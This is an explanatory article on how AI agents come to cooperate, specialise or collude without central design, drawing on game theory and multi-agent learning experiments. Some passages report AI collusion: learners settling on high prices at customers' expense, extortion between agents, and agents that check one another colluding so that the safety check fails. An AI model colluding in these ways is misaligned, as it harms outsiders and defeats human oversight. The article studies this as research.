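# Cooperation, specialisation and collusion among AI agents without central design

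## What counts as cooperation without central design

Cooperation without central design is joint behaviour that arises among AI agents when nobody has assigned their roles or planned how they should act together. The agents may help one another, divide a task or settle on a convention. They may also act together against others, for instance by keeping prices high, or fail to coordinate at all. Researchers study these outcomes using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and experiments in which they put several agents into one environment and record what happens.

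The question now matters in practice because organisations run many agents at once. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report to the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found that firms rarely connected their agents to one another on purpose. But agents working for different people in the same firm can still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase without anyone having planned how they should.

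### Agents and how they come to act

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a goal over many steps. Many of the agents in this research learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a learning rule makes actions that led to reward more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy.

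When several agents learn in one environment, each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. The simplest approach is to ignore this and use independent learners, which each learn from their own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each agent had its own neural network, and no agent reasoned about how the other was learning. The drawback is that each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning), give the example of rock-paper-scissors. If one agent always plays rock, the other's best reply is paper, but only until the first agent learns to play something else.

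A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text. Software around the model runs a loop, which Reid and colleagues break into planning a step, acting with the available tools, and observing the outcome before planning again. A reinforcement-learning agent often starts out acting at random, so if it ends up cooperating, something in its training produced the cooperation. But a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about teamwork, fairness and price wars before the experiment begins, so its cooperation may come from that writing rather than from anything in the experiment.

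Agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect what each other does or knows. They can do this through messages or a shared file, for example. Coordination through traces left in a shared environment is called stigmergy. The agents don't need different designs. Ten running copies of one program count as ten agents because each acts on its own context. Words such as "plan", "cooperate" and "collude" describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, and do not imply human-like understanding or intent. Reid and colleagues give the same caution.

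### A dilemma and a coordination problem

Agents can end up worse off than they need to be for two different reasons, and a small payoff table illustrates each. The first table shows the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent cooperates or defects without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are the conventional ones, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reproduces them.

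| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, and so does B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. An agent that switched to cooperation by itself would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent that defected alone would raise its payoff from 3 to 5.

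A social dilemma is any situation like this, where each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Leibo and colleagues use a slightly wider definition. They write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both. The condition 2R > T + S ensures that two agents cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs above, 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. The prisoner's dilemma is such a hard case because it contains both greed and fear. Repeated play can change the agents' incentives, because an agent can then answer defection with defection.

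Suppose two agents have to produce a working program. One must write the code and the other test it, and if both pick the same job, they fail.

| | B writes | B tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A tests** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither agent has any reason to exploit the other here, but the game has two equally good Nash equilibria, and nothing in the table favours one of them. If each agent picks a job by tossing a fair coin, they clash half the time and score 0.5 on average. This is also a Nash equilibrium, though a poor one. Both jobs score 0.5 on average against a partner who chooses this way, so neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. Two copies of a program that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances will pick the same job every time and score nothing, unless something distinguishes them, such as a message, a name or the order in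 which they arrive.

This is a coordination problem, in which agents want the same outcome but must match or divide their actions to reach it. The two programmers must divide the writing and testing between them, while drivers must all use the same side of the road, whichever side that is. An incentive to be unselfish would help in the prisoner's dilemma but would not help the programmers, who already share a goal.

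### Specialisation and collusion

Specialisation means lasting differences in what agents do, beyond chance. If two agents each toss a coin to choose between writing and testing code, they will do different jobs in about half of all rounds, but neither has a role. If one writes in nearly every round and the other tests, they have specialised. Their specialisation is useful only if the group does better because of it, since agents can also fall into distinct habits that contribute nothing.

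Collusion is cooperation, at others' expense, among agents that should compete, check one another or work independently. The prisoner's dilemma table shows how close this is to ordinary cooperation. Suppose A and B are two shops, where cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other shop. If both keep the price high, each gets 3, and the pair has overcome a social dilemma. But their customers pay more, and the table leaves out that loss. An observer who looked only at the two agents could not tell whether to approve of their cooperation, because that depends on who is outside the group and what the agents owe them.

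Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Collusion traditionally involves secrecy and often a broken law, but they note that it can be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm. Their concern extends beyond markets because several proposals for making AI safe rely on one system checking another, and the check fails if the two cooperate. Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate, and tacit when each sustains it by reacting to what the others do, without any agreement or message. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will stay sharp for AI agents, which can communicate in very different ways from humans.

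### How much design a study can hide

Central design is any outside arrangement that fixes who does what: assigned roles, a manager, a joint training signal or a planned protocol. It comes in degrees. A group pattern is emergent if no designer specified it and no agent was instructed to produce it. Judging that requires knowing what the designers did supply, which can be hard to tell from published work. Maisonhaute and colleagues found papers that leave unclear whether training was centralised, or what exactly a "cooperative" reward was. Authors usually do not state that their agents cannot communicate when that is the case.

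A shared reward removes the conflict of interest between agents. Suppose an experimenter gives both agents in the prisoner's dilemma the sum of their two payoffs. Each now gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. An agent therefore gets more by cooperating whatever the other does (6 rather than 5 if the other cooperates, 5 rather than 2 if it doesn't). Agents that learn to cooperate under this reward have not overcome a conflict of interest, though they may have solved a difficult coordination problem.

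The reward also affects how agents divide the work. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources scattered over a map. With a shared reward, the best plan is for each agent to take the resources nearest to it. With individual rewards, an agent can sometimes do better by first taking those closest to its rival, although collecting everything then takes longer. Shared rewards also have a drawback. An agent that moves away from a resource still gets a reward if its partner collects one at that moment, so it may wrongly learn that moving away earned the reward.

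Shared weights are easier to overlook. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and researchers often save effort by training one network for every agent to use. This works against specialisation, and Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) note in *Prism* that agents with fully shared networks often collapse into the same behaviour. A common remedy is to add an identifying label to each agent's observations. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all the agents use one network and learn from one common store of experience, despite the word "independent" in the title, and each observation carries the agent's identity tag "to permit spontaneous role differentiation". The tag gives the agents a difference from which roles can develop, though it does not dictate which agent does what.

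Agents can coordinate without central help after being trained jointly. In one common method, a component called a critic sees information from all the agents during training and helps each to improve. The experimenters then remove the critic, and the agents act on local information alone. Someone who watched only the finished system may not be able to tell that the agents had central help during training.

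Much of the design of a group of language-model agents is in their prompts and environment. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes groups of agents building a computer game under three prompts. Even the least prescriptive prompt asked for cooperation, telling the agents to form teams and work with each other. Another also specified which types of team to form, and the third put a single agent in charge as chief executive.

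A different experiment included both planned and unplanned cooperation. In it, 45 agents with identical prompts and a common forum searched software for security flaws. Anthropic had asked them to review one another's findings, so the reviewing was not emergent. But the agents also came to specialise in particular types of search, which nobody had told them to do.

Varying an arrangement while keeping the rest fixed is the clearest way to find out what it contributes. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for social dilemmas, allows this. Its baseline experiments include agents with individual rewards, both with and without shared weights, and agents with common rewards.

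### Three questions to ask of a result

Whether a pattern arose without central design depends on whether anyone asked for it, which they may have done through the reward, the training method or the prompt. The answer can differ for different parts of the same behaviour. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, observe that differences between agents can be engineered, for example by giving each a persona, or can arise during learning. The two may look the same in the final behaviour, so we have to examine the set-up to tell them apart.

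Researchers often call a result emergent simply because a group outperformed its members working alone. Riedl and Rosas consider this too informal and propose a stricter criterion, under which behaviour is emergent only if the parts together carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. This differs from the sense of "emergent" defined above, because a team with assigned roles could meet their criterion.

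Whatever the criterion for cooperation, the group has to be compared with a fair baseline. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, a group of agents found more than ten times as many flaws as agents working separately. But the group also processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds came from parts of the software outside the area assigned to the separate agents. Within that area, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. For collusion, the natural baseline is agents that compete, and the group's gain over that baseline is a measure of the harm.

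One test of cooperation is whether it survives a change of partners, since agents that have always worked together may depend on conventions that no newcomer shares. Hammond and colleagues tested this with language models that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The result shows that two agents with the same goal can fail badly together because each follows a sensible rule. It does not show how often agents would develop incompatible conventions on their own, because the experimenters deliberately trained the models on conflicting ones. The risk that cooperation depends on shared conventions is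 greatest in self-play, the common practice of training agents only with copies of themselves or with partners that use the same learning method.

### Four kinds of evidence

Theory works out what agents would do under stated assumptions, and it applies to real systems only as far as those assumptions hold. Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents can show which rewards and environments lead to cooperation, though usually in small artificial games. Experiments with language-model agents test systems much closer to those in use and can change one condition at a time, but the models may be repeating what they absorbed from human text. Observational studies follow agents working outside controlled experiments. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, for example, covers the AI Village, a project whose organisers gave agents a shared goal, a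 computer each and a group chat. Such studies rarely have a comparison group, so it is hard to tell what caused the behaviour they report.

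## What theory predicts about cooperation and division of labour

Repeated play can deter defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that defects in one round may receive lower payoffs in later ones. A short calculation gives how much agents must value future payoffs for this to work.

### When repeated play can sustain cooperation

Suppose both agents play grim trigger, which means that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A payoff one round ahead is worth d times as much to an agent as the same payoff now, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. It can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be another round. Designers of reinforcement-learning agents usually choose such a number to set how heavily later rewards count.

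An agent that goes on cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

An agent that defects gets T once and P in every round after that, which is worth

T + dP / (1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for d is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At d = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At d = 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25, so the threat of punishment does not deter defection. The same calculation applies to firms that keep prices high together, with R as each firm's share of the cartel's profit.

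The threat of permanent defection is credible because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. But it works only if each agent can see what the other did. It also fails if both know which round is the last. Both will defect in that round whatever happened earlier, so nothing deters defection in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Under grim trigger, a single mistake also ends cooperation for good. An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move, so it stops punishing as soon as the other cooperates again.

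### The folk theorem and its limit

Threats can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The folk theorem, a family of results, covers nearly every average payoff that the game can produce and that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. If the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields that payoff or comes very close to it.

In the prisoner's dilemma an agent can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. If A and B alternate between a round of mutual cooperation and a round in which A defects while B cooperates, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. A is exploiting B, but B still gets more than 1, so the threat of permanent defection can keep a patient B in this arrangement. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

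The folk theorem therefore establishes that cooperation is possible, but leaves open whether learners will find it. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to agents that learn. One of the methods it studies is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating how much each action will earn in the long run and updates it as rewards come in. The paper proves that independent Q-learners that remember a fixed number of recent rounds can settle on almost any payoff the folk theorem allows, provided their tables start close to those of the equilibrium in question. It does not show how agents that start out acting at random would get there. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that some Q-learners trained in self-play do, at least under the right settings.

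The way agents explore can also determine which equilibrium they reach. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) analysed agents that hold beliefs about one another's policies, test those beliefs against what they observe, and explore less when they are doing well, so the agent doing worst is the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement. As exploration becomes rare, the agents spend nearly all their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the worst-off agent's payoff. This would favour the even split of 3 each over the 4 and 1.5 above. In a market, where customers are outside the group of learning agents, the same process favours collusion. However, these agents are much more sophisticated than independent learners, because they model the other agents and work out a near-best reply.

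### Why independent learners drift to defection

Many learning rules follow a gradient, which means that they change the policy slightly in whichever direction raises the agent's own reward fastest. Take the single-round dilemma, and let A cooperate with probability x and B with probability y. Weighting the four cells of the payoff table by how often they occur, A's expected payoff is

1 + 4y − x − xy.

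If A raises x slightly, A's expected payoff changes at the rate −1 − y, which is negative whatever B does. A therefore learns to cooperate less, and by the same argument so does B.

Suppose A and B each start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, which gives each an average payoff of 2.25. Each then takes a learning step of 0.1 times the gradient of its own payoff, which lowers its probability of cooperating to 0.35. If B had stayed at 0.5, A's step would have raised A's payoff to 2.475. Because B takes the same step, A's payoff falls to about 1.93. Further steps lower both agents' probabilities of cooperating and their payoffs until both always defect.

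Each learner here makes the other's environment unstable, because A's payoff from a given policy changes whenever B updates. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues note that in more complicated games the agents' policies may cycle or move chaotically and never settle.

Repeating the game can make cooperation possible, because a policy can then depend on what the other agent did last. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, worked out when gradient learners come to cooperate. In their game, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by a larger amount b. A strategy consists of two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly the agent reciprocates.

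If A cooperates a little more often, B's rate of cooperation changes by r_B times as much. Each extra unit of cooperation costs A the amount c and brings back b × r_B. A's gradient therefore points towards more cooperation only if

r_B > c / b.

When the benefit is twice the cost, A lowers both of its probabilities of cooperating, p and q, unless B is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. If B's p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that B meets this condition is one in eight. As A's probabilities approach zero, so does the difference between them, and B loses its reason to cooperate too. Pairs of such learners typically end in mutual defection even though the repeated game has cooperative equilibria. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) describes the same difficulty: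 when agents have many possible policies, a wider range of starting points often leads learners to constant defection than to conditional cooperation.

A large population of learners can end up cooperating even when an isolated pair would drift to defection. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners, each playing all the others. When all learned at the same rate, they all ended up defecting. When the rates varied widely around the same average, the population moved to generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and in this case forgave about half of all defections. In both cases the agents first became unforgiving. But with varied rates, some slow learners that had started out highly reciprocal were still highly reciprocal when forgiveness was at its lowest, and their presence made cooperation beneficial for the rest. Small random errors in learning had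 a similar effect in a population, but did not stop an isolated pair from ending up in defection. Theory therefore predicts the drift to defection much less firmly for a large, varied group than for two simple learners.

### Opponent shaping

A naive learner updates its policy as if the other agent will not change. An agent that uses opponent shaping accounts for how its own policy changes what the other agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA.

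Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their long-run rewards. A naive agent 1 changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁, where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ and δ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent aims to maximise the reward it would get after the opponent's next update. It assumes that the opponent is naive and will change θ₂ by η∇₂V₂, with η as the opponent's step size. For small steps, this leads to the update

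δ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive update. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's reward changes with agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction of agent 2's learning. The raised T only arranges the numbers so that they can be multiplied. The product pushes agent 1 towards policies that lead agent 2 to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

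LOLA's extra term does not always favour cooperation. In the single-round game above, A's payoff rises by 4 − x for each unit increase in B's cooperation. But B's gradient is −1 − x, so the more A cooperates, the more B gains by defecting. The extra term is therefore proportional to −(4 − x), and A moves towards defection even faster than a naive learner would. In a repeated game, however, memory lets A make its cooperation conditional on B's. That raises r_A, and once r_A exceeds c / b, B's own gradient favours cooperation. Two self-interested LOLA agents can arrive at tit-for-tat this way, as they usually did in Foerster and colleagues' experiments.

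LOLA has a flaw when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes this as "arrogant" behaviour, since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. LOLA also needs to know the opponent's policy parameters, or to estimate them from its moves. Most later methods also need some information about the opponent, according to Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They trained a learning rule that, once in use, relies only on the agent's own payoffs and its record of play. But when two copies met during training, the training procedure credited both with the average of their payoffs. Because the copies shared this training signal, cooperation between them is weak evidence of what would happen without central design.

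An agent can also use shaping to exploit its partner. The best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, which means rewarding it for cooperating but keeping the larger share of the gains. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, build on earlier work in which two agents that try to extort each other push each other towards cooperation. They argue that neither agent needs an explicit model of the other's learning. An agent that adapts to its partner within a game can be extorted during that game, while slower updates to its weights teach it to extort others. It has a reason to adapt only if it meets varied partners and has to work out from their moves whom it is facing. If so, agents that train against a single partner, or receive a label identifying each partner, should fall back into defection, as they did in the paper's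 own experiments.

### When dividing the work pays

Agents that share a goal face no cooperation dilemma, but they may still do better if each sticks to one job, partly because practice can make them more productive. Suppose an agent that spends a share h of its time on a job produces h² units, so that each extra hour adds more than the last, and that a program is only as good as the weaker of its code and its testing. Two agents that each divide their time evenly produce 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 units of code and 0.5 units of testing. If one only writes code and the other only tests, they produce 1 unit of each. If output were √h instead, so that each extra hour added less than the last, the two generalists would produce about 1.41 units of each and the specialists only 1.

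*The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* lists accelerating returns as the most studied of three routes to division of labour in biology. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) derives a more general condition for AI agents. Differences between agents help when the reward favours uneven effort within each job but even results across jobs, as in the example with h². The advantage disappears with the opposite curvature.

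A second reason is that switching tasks reduces how much a worker gets done. *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor* models this loss as idle time whenever a worker changes task. If each piece of work takes four steps and each switch takes two, an agent that switches after every piece loses a third of its time. It could lose much less by working in batches, so the time lost to switching, on its own, favours long stretches at one job but not necessarily permanent roles.

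Bottlenecks are the third reason. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, start with generalists, who each carry out the whole task, and calculate how much one more of them would add. They adapt Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence. Let fᵢ be the share of total time that subtask i takes, and Bᵢ the number of agents that can work on it at once. An Nth agent speeds up that subtask by the factor

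sᵢ = min(N, Bᵢ) / min(N − 1, Bᵢ),

and speeds up the whole task by

S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₘ/sₘ),

where m is the number of subtasks. They call S the task's parallelizability. For two agents, sᵢ is 1 if only one can work on the subtask at a time and 2 if there is room for both, so S lies between 1 and 2. The lower it is, the less a second generalist adds, and the more specialisation the model predicts.

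Suppose writing takes 60% of the time and testing 40%, and there is only one test machine. Both agents can write at once, but only one can test. Then

S = 1 / (0.6/2 + 0.4/1) = 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43.

With a second test machine, S rises to 2.

The formula does not give the speed of specialists, but their speed is easy to work out here. If one agent always writes and the other always tests, the writer is slower, taking 0.6 units of time per program. The pair therefore works 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as fast as one agent. This is faster than the generalists' 1.43 with one machine, but slower than their 2 with two machines.

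The figure of 1.43 assumes that generalists never work on different subtasks at the same time. If they staggered their work so that one wrote while the other tested, the figure would rise to 2, because a single machine would be in use only 80% of the time and would be enough for both. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such overlap. It also assumes that agents are equally able and lose no time switching tasks or coordinating. A bottleneck is therefore a reason to specialise mainly when taking turns is difficult. Even so, the model predicted fairly well which teams would specialise in a simulated kitchen.

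### How small differences can grow into roles

Even when dividing the work pays, identical agents still have to settle who does what. Research on insect colonies offers an answer that needs no manager and no messages. In the response-threshold model, each task gives off a stimulus s, such as the hunger of larvae, which grows while the task is neglected and falls as workers attend to it. Each worker has a threshold θ for the task. Liang and Cai (2026), in *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers*, write the probability that the worker takes it up as

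sⁿ / (sⁿ + θⁿ),

which is one half when the stimulus equals the threshold. The exponent n sets how sharply the probability rises around that point.

In *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg let the thresholds change with experience. A worker's threshold for a task falls whenever it performs the task and rises whenever it doesn't. For example, two identical workers with thresholds of 5, a stimulus of 5 and n = 2 each have a 50% chance of working. If by luck only one works, and each threshold moves by 1, the thresholds become 4 and 6. With the same stimulus, the chances of working are then 61% and 41%. If the same thing happens again, they become 74% and 34%. The active worker also keeps the stimulus low, which makes the other worker even less likely to do this task and leaves that worker free for other tasks. If the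 active worker stops, the stimulus grows until the other takes over.

The evidence from insects is mixed. Liang and Cai cite an experiment in which individual experience alone produced a lasting division of labour among otherwise identical ants. But Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, concluded that the division of labour in real colonies needs a richer explanation. When Liang and Cai copied the rule directly into an optimisation program, the division of labour broke down. It lasted only when a worker's threshold depended on how its success compared with the average. The original rule reinforces doing a task whether or not the worker does it well, so it can produce roles that don't benefit the group.

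### Predictions that experiments can test

If the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation, cooperation should break down when the discount factor falls below the threshold or when agents cannot see past moves. If an experimenter makes one agent defect, a partner relying on threats should retaliate. A partner that keeps cooperating must have some other reason, which is plausible for language models trained on human writing about fairness. Among independent learners, pairs that start near a reciprocal strategy should keep cooperating much more often than pairs that start at random. Populations with varied learning rates should cooperate in some games where populations with a single learning rate do not.

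Adding a second workstation at a bottleneck should make agents specialise less, and making it harder to switch jobs should make them stay in one job longer. The threshold model also predicts that if roles grow out of chance differences among identical agents, different agents should end up in a given role each time the experimenter restarts the group. If the same agent takes the same role in every run, something in the set-up probably distinguished it from the start. Roles that depend on experience should also fade when the experimenter erases what the agents have learned.

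## Reinforcement-learning experiments on cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by picking a move, but in most real dilemmas it has to learn a whole course of action, such as hunting with a partner or looking after a shared resource. Leibo and colleagues designed their 2017 experiments around this difference, using games they called sequential social dilemmas. These games have many steps, and a policy, rather than a single move, counts as cooperation or defection. The payoffs from matching such policies against each other must still satisfy the conditions on R, P, S and T that define a social dilemma.

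### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues put two independent learners on a small grid in both of their games, for episodes of 1,000 steps. In Gathering, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward directly, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out. After 40 million steps of training in each setting, they measured how often agents fired while both were in play.

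Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and fired less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. To classify the dilemma, the experimenters took agents from the peaceful settings as cooperators and agents from the aggressive settings as defectors, matched them in every combination and averaged the payoffs. When the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An agent could gain by removing a peaceful rival, and an agent that never fired never had the apples to itself.

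In the game Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Cooperation, measured as the average number of wolves present at a capture, increased when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when wolves could be farther away and still count as present. The agents found two ways of cooperating that nobody had specified. Sometimes they met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

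Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, while hunting together is harder than hunting alone, and larger networks learn the harder behaviour more easily. If they are right, more capable learners will not necessarily be more cooperative or more hostile.

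Agents with a higher discount factor, which give more weight to later rewards, defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, the benefit of removing a rival comes later, as extra time alone with the apples, so patience makes attacking more attractive, whereas in the theory of repeated play patience helps to sustain cooperation. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

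### Why plain learners fail at Cleanup and Harvest

Many later experiments use two games for larger groups. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets up both games for groups of five. In both, each apple gives a reward of 1, and an agent can fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate river. On each step, new waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40% of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and every episode starts with the river so dirty that none grow. Agents can clear the waste, but not while they are picking apples. Each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if they all stay there, nobody gets any apples.

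In Harvest, agents cooperate by limiting how quickly they pick apples. The chance that a picked apple grows back on a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it: 5% for three or more, 2% for two, 0.5% for one and zero for none. If its surroundings don't change, an apple in a dense patch therefore returns after 20 steps on average, and one with a single other apple nearby returns after 200. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers, so the whole group loses it.

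Plain independent learners do badly at both games, partly because their interests conflict and partly because some consequences are delayed. Picking an apple brings an immediate reward, while cleaning produces apples that appear later and somewhere else, where other agents may eat them. A rule that reinforces whatever came shortly before a reward is therefore unlikely to reinforce cleaning. Similarly, the harm from picking the last apple in a patch comes later and falls on everyone.

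### Adding social motives

The most direct remedy is to reward each agent for what the others earn. This removes much of the dilemma, but it means the designer builds in the cooperation. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that this raised the group's total in both games. But in Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 points in total left at least one agent with a score of zero or below.

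Hughes and colleagues gave agents an aversion to inequality instead. On each step, agent i in a group of N learns from the adjusted reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its ordinary reward, eᵢ is a running total of its recent rewards in which older ones count for less, and the sums run over the other agents j. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, which the paper compares to envy. The β term penalises it for having more, which resembles guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 10 and the others have 2 each. At those values, guilt costs the leading agent 0.4 on that step, and envy costs each of the others 10.

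Guilt worked well in Cleanup because an agent with more than its share could reduce its penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to do most of the cleaning. Envy did not help in Cleanup but worked better than guilt in Harvest, where one envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples because it fined agents that picked too many. However, the fines used up much of the group's gains.

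When the experimenters delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. The motive therefore seems to work largely by giving agents an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise come much later. The experimenters gave agents a concern for equality and let them see each other's recent rewards, but did not tell them to clean, hold back or fine anyone. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so most of the group had to share the motive.

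Jaques and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for influencing others. The agent compares a second agent's likely next action, given what the first has just done, with the average over everything the first might have done instead. Its reward increases with the difference. In one Cleanup run, an agent with this reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so others could infer from its movements that there was an apple outside their view. This version needed direct access to the other agents' policies, but in a later one each agent learned its own model for predicting the others.

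The totals below come from Jaques and colleagues, who took the figures for inequity aversion from the earlier work.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, using the others' actual policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All the added motives beat plain learning, but no version of the influence reward beats inequity aversion in both games. The totals are an imperfect measure of cooperation. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to pick apples, and the group's total rose because one fewer agent was picking. Jaques and colleagues left those runs out.

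The influence reward has no term for cooperation, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent might influence another without helping it. In these games, giving other agents useful information happened to be a good way to influence them. The researchers added the social motive by hand, but whether it led to cooperation depended on the game.

### Reputation and punishment

In theory, an agent may also cooperate to protect its reputation so that others treat it better later. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a reputation system made learners cooperate only if they also received an added reward.

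*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a reward to Cleanup. It penalised agents for cleaning less than the group's average and, about fifteen times more weakly, for cleaning more. If nobody cleans, nobody is penalised, so the penalty does not by itself start the cleaning. But once one agent cleans, the others are penalised for cleaning less. Agents cleaned more and earned more when they could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned than when the experimenters scrambled this information. The 120 people who played the same game also cleaned more and earned more in identifiable groups than in anonymous ones.

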